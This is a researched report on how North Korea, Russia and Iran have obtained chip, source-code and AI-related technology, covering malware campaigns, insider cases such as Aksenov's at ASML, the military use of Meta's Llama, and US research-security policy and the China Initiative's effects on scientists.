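Microsoft (2026) found that the malware searched browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and collected browsing history and lists of installed and running programs. On some computers, which Microsoft called high-value targets, the hackers installed a second backdoor that gave them lasting control. Two days after the attack, Microsoft attributed it with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, because the servers and methods matched the group's earlier operations.

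Mastra's code is public, so the hackers did not need to steal it. Its users were more valuable targets because people who build AI agents often have private code and API keys for commercial models on their computers. Microsoft warned that the attack had put passwords and keys at risk, and one of the security alerts it told customers to watch for concerns searches for AI tools. But Microsoft did not report that the hackers had taken any AI research, and the malware's built-in list covered only wallets.

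Microsoft says Sapphire Sleet mainly aims to steal cryptocurrency. The group also seeks intellectual property, but only if it is related to cryptocurrency trading and blockchains. In April 2026 it had attacked Axios, a widely used package for sending web requests that has no particular connection to AI. The group probably chose Mastra because many developers install it, not because it is AI software.

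### Andariel and North Korea's own AI research

Other North Korean hackers do steal technology for the state. In July 2024 American, British and South Korean agencies issued a joint advisory on Andariel, a hacking group within North Korea's military intelligence service, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. They accused the group of stealing defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering secrets to advance the country's weapons programmes. The group's listed targets included tanks, missile defence systems, uranium enrichment and 3D printing. They also included drones, autonomous underwater vehicles and robot machinery, whose designs could well include AI software, although AI itself was not listed.

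US prosecutors charged Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of the North Korean hacking group Andariel, with extorting American hospitals and using the ransoms to finance attacks on military and technology targets. The hackers took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one defence contractor, much of it dating from 2010 or earlier. A group that attacks one target for money may therefore attack the next for a military purpose.

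In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Song Kum Hyok, whom it connected to both the remote-worker scheme and Andariel. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* describes him as a senior Andariel officer at the scheme's "operational core". If that is right, a worker who came across valuable AI research could easily pass it to military spies. Cyberwarrior76 thinks it more likely that the hackers and false hires have no common command but share people who create fake companies and launder money.

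North Korea has a reason to want AI technology, especially for weapons. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un watched a test of attack drones and called AI development a top priority, according to state media. The country also has its own AI researchers, whose work Hyuk Kim, then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, surveyed for the website 38 North in January 2024. He found a state AI research institute dating from 2013, and studies that applied machine learning to war games, nuclear reactor safety and the response to Covid-19.

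Some of these researchers had worked with foreign scholars, including some in China. Joint research can teach them methods they would otherwise have to develop or steal. It may also breach sanctions, because a 2016 UN resolution restricts scientific cooperation with people who represent North Korea. But joint research is not theft if the foreign partners share their work willingly, and Hyuk Kim's survey doesn't show that the North Koreans relied on stolen material.

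### How to recognise a deliberate effort to steal AI research

The most convincing evidence that North Korea seeks AI research would be an order to look for it. Google found similar evidence for the Chinese group UNC6508, whose search terms showed which subjects interested it. Nobody has published a comparable list or order on AI from North Korea. The chat messages that Stykas copied are an obvious place to look for one, although the hackers in them may belong to teams that only target cryptocurrency.

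North Korean workers' choice of employers could also indicate whether they want AI research. If they did, they would apply repeatedly to a few leading AI companies, perhaps for research jobs that paid less than other work they could get. The public examples don't fit that pattern. In June 2025 a suspected North Korean applied to be an AI architect at Nisos, according to Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026), and a year earlier the security-training company KnowBe4 had hired one for its internal AI team. Neither company develops frontier models, and the high pay for AI jobs is enough to explain both applications. Anthropic's statement that false applicants had targeted it might be more significant, but the company did not say which country they came from.

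A worker's behaviour after being hired would be better evidence of motive than the job title. Copying training code, ignoring available money and staying silent for months would suggest spying, while an early ransom demand would suggest extortion. North Korea accounts for a large share of the intrusions into technology companies that CrowdStrike recorded, but by this test that is weak evidence of interest in AI, because the main group was mostly after money.

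Even a confirmed theft of model weights would not show why North Korea took them, since it could sell them or hold them for ransom. TeamPCP, the gang that offered Mistral's code for sale, apparently had no plan to train a model with it. To establish a motive other than money, investigators would have to trace the material to a North Korean laboratory or weapons project. That is difficult because the country publishes so little, and there is no public record of anyone having done it.

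## What is documented about Russia and Iran?

The public record on Russia and Iran consists of a few cases involving chips, source code and university research. Only one includes a statement by an intelligence service that a foreign state's spies were looking for AI.

### The Russian officer in The Hague

In December 2020 the Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service, AIVD (2020), announced that it had disrupted a Russian spy network in the country's technology industry. An officer of the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service, had built the network while working as a diplomat at the embassy in The Hague. All his sources worked or had worked in the Dutch high-tech sector, and he paid some of them. A second SVR officer supported him. The Netherlands expelled both men. Moscow called the expulsions "provocative" and said it would retaliate, according to AFP's *Dutch Expel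 2 Russian Diplomats for Spying* (2020).

The officer's interests included AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology. If AIVD's account is right, the Russian state directed this operation, because a government officer was collecting the information. The public cases of AI theft by Chinese engineers and companies contain no equally clear evidence of state direction.

It is much less clear what he obtained. AIVD thought he had very likely harmed the organisations where his sources worked, but it did not name the organisations or describe the information the sources gave him. He may have received valuable AI research, or only information about chips.

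His list of interests also led to speculation about the victims. The Dutch newspaper NRC initially linked the case to Eindhoven University of Technology and to ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the circuits on the world's most advanced chips. NRC later withdrew the suggestion, according to *NRC removes suggestion of role TU/e and ASML in espionage incident*, an article in the university's own news outlet, Cursor. Cursor reports that NRC's journalist had relied on that list, which does not identify a victim.

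### What German Aksenov sent to Russia

ASML was a victim in the case of German Aksenov, a Russian engineer. In 2015 he joined Mapper, a start-up in Delft developing machines to write chip patterns with electron beams. A Russian state company had helped finance Mapper, according to Computable's *ASML opnieuw dupe van bedrijfsspionage* (2024). After Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, ASML hired many of its engineers, including Aksenov. He later worked for the Dutch chip manufacturer NXP.

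For about 18 months, until August 2024, Aksenov sent files from both companies to a person in Russia. The files described chipmaking equipment and the steps for setting up several manufacturing processes. Investigators found a large number of company files at his home, and the court did not believe he had needed them for his work. Aksenov said he had kept ASML's files for his own use, but he admitted giving advice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*.

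On 10 July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced him to three years in prison. Prosecutors had asked for four years. They alleged he had delivered USB sticks in Moscow and received €40,000 in cash, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). The court rejected several of their allegations. The table draws on Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment, and on reports by Lyons (2025) and the Associated Press (2025).

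| Allegation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entering ASML's and NXP's computer systems without permission | Guilty |
| Sending chip-making files to a person in Russia through messaging apps and Google Drive | Guilty of illegal technical assistance |
| Taking similar files to Russia on USB sticks | Acquitted |
| Receiving payment for the information | Acquitted |
| Helping to set up a chip production line, as he had offered to do | Acquitted, because he never provided the help |

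The link to Russian intelligence also remained an allegation. Vifflin (2025), in *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files*, reported that prosecutors accused Aksenov of giving files to contacts of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Before the trial, the newspaper NRC had named the SVR instead. In press accounts of the judgment, the court describes the recipient only as a person in Russia. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025) therefore overstated the judgment by reporting that the court had sentenced him for transferring technology to Russian intelligence.

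Dutch prosecutors did not need to prove a link to the Russian state, because EU sanctions forbid this kind of technical assistance to people in Russia, whoever they work for. A US charge of economic espionage would have required proof of an intended benefit to the Russian government. Prosecutors alleged that the recipient worked at a Russian engineering centre, and Computable reported that the centre's customers included the arms manufacturer Rostec. This makes it plausible that the files benefited Russia's arms industry, but it does not show that a government agency asked for them.

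The files were not especially advanced. NRC reported that investigators found 105 documents from ASML and 88 from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC on Aksenov's devices. Some of the ASML documents were confidential presentations, but none was a blueprint for a machine. Specialists told NRC that much of the information was fairly generic. The judges wrote that the age of the information was irrelevant because it could be "of great value to a country with a (much) lower level of knowledge".

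Aksenov's former wife said he was in contact with Russian scientists in late 2023 about a factory for 28-nanometre chips. Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip, so such a factory could in principle produce simple AI chips, but nothing close to those companies now use to train frontier models. NRC considered missiles and drones the more likely use. The case is good evidence that someone in Russia wanted Western chip technology, but only weak evidence that they wanted it for AI.

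Aksenov had 14 days to appeal, and it is unclear whether he did. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists the Rotterdam judgment among recent Dutch cases.

### Russian hackers inside Microsoft

The SVR also has skilled hackers. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments identify as part of the SVR, had been reading the emails of some of the company's senior executives. The group had got in the previous November by trying common passwords on an old test account. In March 2024 Microsoft said the group had used information from the emails to reach some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems.

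Microsoft did not say that any of the code concerned AI. It found that the hackers had first searched for what the company knew about them, which suggests that they were not initially looking for AI research. But the intrusion shows that a Russian intelligence service can reach source code inside one of the world's largest technology companies, which also runs OpenAI's models in its data centres. An AI developer with a smaller security team could not safely assume that its own code was protected.

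### The phone-chip files opened in Iran

The most recent case linked to Iran also involves processors. In February 2026 the FBI arrested three engineers in San Jose, California: Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister Soroor. The sisters worked at Google before moving to another technology company. Khosravi worked at a third, which prosecutors call Company 2.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that Samaneh Ghandali, while working at Google, transferred hundreds of files to an outside communications platform, into channels labeled with the three defendants' first names. Her sister, Soroor Ghandali, allegedly transferred more files. The defendants then allegedly copied Google's secrets to personal devices and to the work devices Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali had from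 other employers.

Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She signed a statement saying she had shared nothing confidential. Prosecutors say that she and Khosravi then looked up how to delete communications and spent months photographing computer screens showing confidential information from Google and Company 2. Photographing a screen leaves no record of a copied file, so an employer's monitoring software is much less likely to detect it.

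In December 2023 the couple travelled to Iran. The night before they left, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen. While they were in Iran, those photographs were opened on one of her personal devices, and Khosravi opened other files. The files that prosecutors specifically describe the couple opening in Iran all contained Company 2's secrets, not Google's.

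Prosecutors named no Iranian company, agency or official as a recipient. They charged the three with trade-secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction, but not economic espionage. The US Attorney, Craig Missakian, mentioned people who steal technology "to benefit countries that wish us ill", but none of the charges requires proof of such a benefit. The photographs taken the day before the flight are suspicious and could have been meant for someone in Iran. But copying Google's files to other employers' devices would make more sense if the three wanted to use them in their own careers.

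The connection to AI is also weak. Press reports identified the Google product as Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones, which is different from the tensor processing units for data centres whose designs Linwei Ding took. Part of a Tensor chip runs small AI models on the phone, but prosecutors said the stolen secrets concerned "processor security and cryptography and other technologies".

All three are presumed innocent. They were due back in court on 20 February 2026 for a hearing about their lawyers, and it is unclear how far the case has moved since.

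### The Mabna Institute and the universities

US prosecutors made a much stronger claim about the Iranian state in an older case. In March 2018 they charged nine Iranians connected to the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company, with hacking universities on behalf of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces with its own intelligence service. According to the indictment, two of the men founded the company around 2013 to help Iranian universities and research organisations get foreign scientific material.

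The hackers studied a professor's publications, then emailed him, posing as a colleague at another university who had read his work. Links in the email led to a copy of his own university's login page, which recorded his password. Prosecutors said the group targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000 of them. The victims worked at 144 American universities and 176 in 21 other countries.

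The hackers allegedly used these accounts to take 31.5 terabytes of academic data, including journals, theses and electronic books. Prosecutors said American universities had spent about $3.4 billion to obtain and access such material. That figure does not measure what the hackers gained or what the universities lost, since the universities still had their copies.

The material went to the Revolutionary Guards and Iranian universities, and the group also sold it through two websites. One site sold articles to anyone in Iran, and the other offered access to foreign university libraries through stolen accounts. The scheme therefore seems to have both served the state and made money.

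Prosecutors described theft across all academic fields and did not single out AI. Much of the stolen material was expensive but already published, unlike an AI company's secret training methods. The defendants remained outside the United States, so no jury has tested the claim about the Revolutionary Guards.

### What intelligence services think the two countries want

In its annual report for 2025, AIVD (2026) described spying as a core task of Russia's services, which use people and hacking to get secrets, knowledge and technology. Some of their officers pose as scientists or journalists. The services also help Russia's defence industry obtain technology and dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. AIVD thinks Russian hackers who break into government systems mainly want information on subjects such as support for Ukraine.

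AIVD reports that Russian hackers use AI to automate attacks and that AI can improve disinformation. It does not list AI among the technologies that Russia is trying to steal, and its account of Iran is similar. Iranian hackers target dissidents, journalists, experts on the Middle East and Western officials, while Iran seeks foreign materials and equipment to rebuild the nuclear and missile programmes that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

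An earlier Dutch assessment named Russia, China and Iran as the main threats to Dutch knowledge, because all three need Western technology for their economies and armed forces. In its account of the assessment, Ad Valvas, the newspaper of VU Amsterdam, mentions AI in connection with China's military ambitions.

American intelligence agencies also concentrate on China when they write about AI. In their 2026 threat assessment, they called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in the field, according to Defense One (2026). That judgement is about ability, not theft, but it helps explain where American investigators look first. In Britain, parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in July 2025 that Iran's activity appeared less strategic and smaller in scale than that of Russia and China, though it was considering Iran's activity as a whole, not theft of AI.

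Public assessments leave out a great deal, so the agencies may have found something even though they have made no accusation. But AIVD named AI as a Russian target in 2020, and it would have had little reason to hide a similar finding in 2026 unless an investigation was still under way.

### Low effort or poor visibility?

Russia and Iran may appear so rarely in the record because they make little effort to steal AI. Russia's intelligence services have a war to support, and its weapons factories need ordinary chips and components more urgently than a language model. Russia also has far less computing power and far fewer AI companies than China, so it could make less use of a stolen training method. Its developers can legally build on foreign models. In 2025 Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, said it had used the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for training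 one of its main models.

CrowdStrike attributed only small shares of state intrusions into technology companies to Russia and Iran, which also suggests low effort. But these shares cannot rule out the other explanation, that the two countries steal more than anyone notices.

Aksenov's case shows how easily that can happen. ASML's logs recorded that on 16 and 17 December 2020 he downloaded documents he did not need, but no alarm went off. NRC reported that police arrested him in August 2024 after a report from AIVD, and that ASML and NXP learned of the espionage suspicions that October. WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025) reports instead that the companies discovered the unauthorised access and reported it. NRC's version is more detailed and fits better with the lack of an alarm. If it is correct, Aksenov's employers might never have noticed what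 he was doing without the intelligence service.

Yvo Amar, a Dutch sanctions lawyer, told WorldECR that this was, to his knowledge, the first Dutch case about sending technical assistance abroad digitally. He said such cases are rare because the authorities find them extremely hard to trace. Dutch law was another obstacle to prosecution. In 2020, working secretly for a foreign intelligence service was not in itself a crime, so a source who had passed on no official or trade secret might never have appeared in court. The law changed in May 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *More forms of espionage to be a criminal offence* (2025).

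However, poor visibility affects the record on China too. AIVD believes that the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and stop only a small part of China's cyberattacks in time. If investigators found only one in ten of each country's thefts, China would still have many more recorded cases than Russia. Poor visibility can explain the difference only if Russian and Iranian thefts are harder to find than Chinese ones, or if fewer people look for them.

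Both are possible. American agencies prioritise China, and stolen AI may be easier to recognise there because Chinese companies sell their models to the public, where competitors can examine them. A Russian weapons laboratory would not release its models. But sanctions make dealings with Russia and Iran more suspicious from the start, and in Europe they let prosecutors convict someone like Aksenov without proving who was behind him.

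Low effort is the better explanation for Russia's recent record, at least on AI itself. It fits what AIVD says about Russian priorities, though the expulsion of many Russian officers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine has also made it harder for Russia's services to run sources in Europe. But the SVR was interested in AI in 2020, before language models became so valuable, and has since broken into Microsoft. It could turn to AI companies quickly if Moscow's priorities changed.

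There is too little evidence about Iran to choose between the two explanations. The Mabna case suggests that Iran was willing to steal research on a large scale, but the case is old and was not about AI. The 2026 indictment alleges that secret files were opened in Iran, but does not show that anyone there had asked for them.

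## Does open research expose a country to theft or make theft pointless?

Open research leaves less to steal, but only because it gives foreign states, including their armed forces, knowledge they might otherwise steal. A country that restricts openness may keep some knowledge from its rivals, but it risks slower progress and fewer foreign scientists. The evidence on those risks is better than the evidence on how much theft the restrictions prevent.

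### Four kinds of openness

AI research is open in four ways: researchers publish papers, companies publish model weights, scientists work with colleagues abroad, and people move between countries. Each gives away something different, so an argument for restricting one may not apply to the others.

A published paper explains a method to anyone who can follow it. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Chinese developers have built on it as freely as American ones. But copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator keeps a temporary lead even if nothing is secret, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). A paper also rarely includes everything needed to make a method work, such as the full code, the data and the experiments that failed. A thief would still want those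 details, along with any work the company has not yet published. Companies now withhold more of that work. Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, whereas leading American companies now keep many of their training methods to themselves.

A foreign state can download an open-weight model and adapt it for purposes the developer forbids, so stealing those weights would be pointless. However, the developer often withholds the training data and training code, and sometimes the weights of a stronger model.

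Through joint projects, a foreign partner gets early access to results and learns skills that are hard to write down, such as how to work out why a training run is failing. The partner may also get an account on the host university's computers, which could make it easier to steal work the university meant to withhold.

Researchers who move to another country can lawfully take their experience with them, but not their employer's files. Linwei Ding, for example, could have taken his skills to a Chinese company without taking Google's documents. So far, the United States has mostly gained from the movement of researchers. Students from China earned 17 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a research summary by the Stanford centre SCCEI. Between 2005 and 2015, about 87 per cent of Chinese graduates of these programmes said they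 would stay in the United States.

Openness also changes which secrets are most valuable. Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, AI developers would differ mainly in computing power and data. A thief would then gain little from stealing methods. Chip designs and the weights of unpublished models would be worth more, since stolen weights save a thief the computing needed to train them.

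### The Chinese military's use of Llama

The best-known example of an open-weight model reaching a foreign army is ChatBIT, a military chatbot that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that the team had started from Llama 2 13B, whose weights Meta had published. The researchers trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions as well.

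The researchers wrote that ChatBIT did better than some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this, or say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. The paper is good evidence that military researchers were experimenting with Llama, but not that Llama had made the PLA more capable.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But it had few ways to enforce the licence once the weights were public. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the team had achieved much, because 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. That comparison is misleading, because Meta had already trained Llama on trillions of tokens before the Chinese team downloaded it, and 100,000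 examples can be plenty for adapting a finished model. The better reason for doubt is that Llama 2 13B was a small model, which Meta had replaced with a newer generation by the time the paper appeared.

Reuters found two other uses of Llama. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft manufacturer that the United States links to the PLA, had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in electronic warfare. Another paper described a system that processed large amounts of data for the police. In its commentary *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), the Singapore research institute RSIS argued that international bodies pay too little attention to military uses of open-source AI. That is probably true, but a rule against such uses would be hard to enforce, as Meta's licence is, because outsiders cannot see what an army runs on its own computers.

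Keeping American weights secret would hinder the PLA less now than in 2024. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their best models, so the PLA can use those instead. An American ban on open-weight models would deny the PLA something important only if American companies were about to publish models clearly better than the Chinese ones. The Llama case is therefore a stronger argument for closing the most advanced models than for closing ordinary ones.

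### The arguments for closing more and for staying open

Supporters of tighter rules worry about universities as well as models. The Trump White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) argues that some foreign governments exploit open research to avoid the cost of doing their own. Committees of the House of Representatives have described joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships as routes by which American-funded knowledge reaches China's armed forces. They are concerned about China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian technology is meant to serve the military too. On this view, it matters little whether anyone broke the law, because the rival gets the knowledge either way.

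William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepted much of this description but told Reuters that China could no longer be shut out because the best Chinese and American AI scientists worked together so much. His centre had found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published papers related to general AI.

The main argument for openness is that it speeds up research, because people can build on each other's work without repeating it. Bostrom argued that one laboratory probably speeds up progress if it decides to publish more. He thought the effect was less clear if a government or a professional norm forces every laboratory to publish, since companies may invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves.

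Openness also helps laboratories recruit. Talented young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputation with future employers, so a laboratory that forbids it may lose them to one that doesn't. A third benefit is outside scrutiny. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists finding bugs and security flaws among the reasons to publish. This benefit is smaller for model weights than for ordinary software, because a developer who learns of a dangerous flaw cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded.

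American researchers can study the papers and models that Chinese developers publish, just as Chinese researchers study American ones. If the United States closed its research and China did not, Americans could still study Chinese work, at least until Beijing restricted Chinese research in response.

Bostrom saw benefits in openness but feared that it would leave the leading AI developers closer together, so that none of them could pause to make a system safe without losing its lead. A successful theft would narrow the gap in the same way. People who share his concern therefore have reason to want more secrecy about how to build powerful models and better protection for those secrets. He thought openness about safety methods was desirable in any case.

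The US government has not settled on either view. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) cites the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan as an example of a government treating openness as a strategic priority. But the White House's 2026 technology strategy does not mention open weights or open-source software, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*. The White House describes its lists of technologies as incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence of a change of policy.

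### Why fundamental research is unrestricted

American policy on open research still rests on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which Ronald Reagan's administration issued in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, it should classify the work. A professor should therefore be able to tell whether a result is secret without guessing whether an official might consider it sensitive.

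Export controls follow the same principle. Under US rules, teaching a foreigner in the United States to use a controlled technology can count as an export and require a licence. Fundamental research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons, as Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore usually join an American university's AI project without a licence if the group plans to publish everything. If a company pays for the project and insists on keeping the results secret, the exemption does not apply, and the university may need a licence, depending on the technology and the student's nationality and affiliation.

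In January 2021, in the last week of his first term, Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It left NSDD-189 in force but required people with significant influence over federally funded research to disclose foreign jobs, funding and other possible conflicts of interest. Joe Biden's administration kept the policy and told agencies to require universities that receive federal money to run research security programmes. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science, now requires security training and restricts awards to people in what the government calls malign foreign talent recruitment programmes.

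Since then the rules have moved from requiring disclosure of foreign partners to banning some of them. The defence law for 2025 bars the Pentagon from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with institutions on one of its lists of foreign security risks, according to a summary by the university association AAU, and the 2026 law extends the restrictions. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, announced further measures in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

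The NSF followed in July with a plan to stop researchers using its money for work with listed entities, many of them Chinese companies, according to AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). The ban would also cover senior researchers who hold positions at those entities or receive funding from them. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that it is due in 2027, after a public consultation. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to examine their ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal funding, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). ThePrint's *US’ new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities* reports that Harvard and MIT were among the 30.

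These rules restrict who can take part in research but not who can read it. A Chinese military laboratory may be barred from a funded American project, but it can still download the resulting paper. The bans therefore make sense only if collaboration transfers more knowledge than the paper does. It often does in AI, where practical experience matters a great deal, but the bans protect only the knowledge that papers leave out.

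The rules also don't cover the most valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* explains that they generally apply to federally funded research, but companies train frontier models largely with their own money. So a university group that plans to publish everything may have to fill in more forms about its foreign partners than a company guarding its model weights.

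Congress considered but did not adopt an amendment to the 2026 defence law that would have required universities to keep track of some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left, and to report any who went to work for listed foreign entities. The amendment would have treated an ordinary career move as a security risk, whether or not the researcher had taken anything secret.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates to get a government certificate before they can study subjects with possible military uses, including AI. In 2021 the government extended the scheme to researchers. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. Screening people before they arrive can prevent access to unpublished work in a way that disclosure forms cannot. But officials must judge applicants by their background and plans, before they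 have done anything wrong.

The United States is trying to attract foreign researchers while making it harder for them to come and stay. In the August strategy the White House promised to attract and keep "top-tier global talent" in fields that matter to national security. According to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026), this departed from the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent "undercuts American workers". AIP noted that the administration had meanwhile introduced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The administration also planned to limit foreign students' initial stays to four years, starting in September.

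### What happened to the academics in the China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. It announced the initiative alongside charges against Fujian Jinhua, the chip manufacturer that a court later cleared. The initiative also led to charges against about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin. Prosecutors usually accused them of hiding ties to Chinese institutions, not of stealing research.

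The table lists six of the best-known cases. It draws mainly on the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021), Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case* (2024), and two 2022 articles by Will Thomas, one from January and *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*.

| Academic | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
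| Gang Chen, MIT | Hiding ties to China | Prosecutors dropped all charges in January 2022 |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hiding a Chinese post while seeking NASA funding | A judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Hiding a job at a Chinese university | A judge threw out his fraud convictions in 2022, and an appeals court reversed the last conviction in 2024 |
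| Mingqing Xiao, Southern Illinois University | Hiding a link to a Chinese university and a bank account | Convicted only of failing to report the account; a year's probation and a $600 fine |
| A materials scientist at Texas A&M University | Hiding ties to Chinese universities from NASA | Pleaded guilty to false statements; 13 months in prison, already served |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard University | Lying about a Chinese university and talent programme | Convicted in December 2021, including of tax offences |

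In July 2021 alone, prosecutors dropped six other cases against researchers. The Justice Department formally ended the initiative on 23 February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

Hiding a foreign post is a problem because a grant agency can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. But concealment is weak evidence of spying. A scientist may leave a post off a form out of carelessness or fear of losing the grant. The think tank FAS notes that prosecutors struggled to link concealment to espionage in court. None of the six cases in the table was about AI, so they don't show how much AI research China has obtained from American universities.

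In September 2025 a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending bill whose accompanying report told the Justice Department to restore the policies of the discontinued China Initiative, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. The Republican congressman Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology. More than 1,000 academics opposed the instruction in a joint letter, and Congress left it out of the final text in January 2026, according to *Community Victory* (2026), from the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF).

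### Did the prosecutions drive scientists away?

The most detailed study of the initiative's effects, *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2023), combines a count of departures with a survey.

The researchers searched a database of more than 200 million scientific papers for authors with common Chinese surnames who had first published at an American institution. They counted an author as having left if the author later gave only addresses abroad. They found 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021, and the annual number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. According to SCCEI, departures increased by 75 per cent after the initiative began. The share of departing scientists who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 per cent in 2010 to 67 per cent in 2021.

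For the survey, they received answers from 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Have considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |
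| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome | 35% |

The figure of 72 per cent overstates the fear because it combines people who felt unsafe with those who were unsure. The supplement to the study's preprint, *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), puts the first group at 51 per cent, still a very large share, and the second at 21 per cent.

The sample may also exaggerate the problem. AASF, which campaigns for these scientists and was founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and professional associations. People affected by the initiative were more likely to respond, and they knew what the survey was for. Xie and colleagues acknowledged both problems but pointed to similar results from two other surveys. One went to every scientist with a Chinese name at 83 universities, and 42 per cent of the Chinese respondents said the initiative or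 FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay, but only about 7 per cent of those invited responded.

The departures are stronger evidence than the survey because they show what people did, but they do not show that the initiative caused them. China was offering returning scientists more money, prestige and research staff throughout the period. The Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020, and 65 per cent of survey respondents gave anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67 per cent who named government investigations. Because the figures are totals rather than rates, they would also rise if the number of Chinese scientists in the United States grew. The researchers dated each move by the first paper from the new address, so some people counted as leaving in 2019 had probably left before the initiative began.

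The preprint's yearly table, which counts only moves to China, shows that they rose by 40 per cent between 2018 and 2021, but they had already risen by 49 per cent in the three years before that. How much the initiative seems to have accelerated departures therefore depends partly on which moves one counts and which years one compares.

Little in the study is specific to AI. In the preprint's table, 298 of the people who moved to China in 2021 were engineers or computer scientists, up from 196 in 2018, but the researchers did not separate out AI specialists. They mention one, Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. An article that circulated on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending him home, but that is not evidence of why he left. A count of departures gives every scientist the same weight, though one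 of Zhu's standing may matter more to a country's AI research than dozens of average ones.

Scientists who stay may also produce less research. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined investigations of foreign ties by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China later published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their NIH funding for several years.

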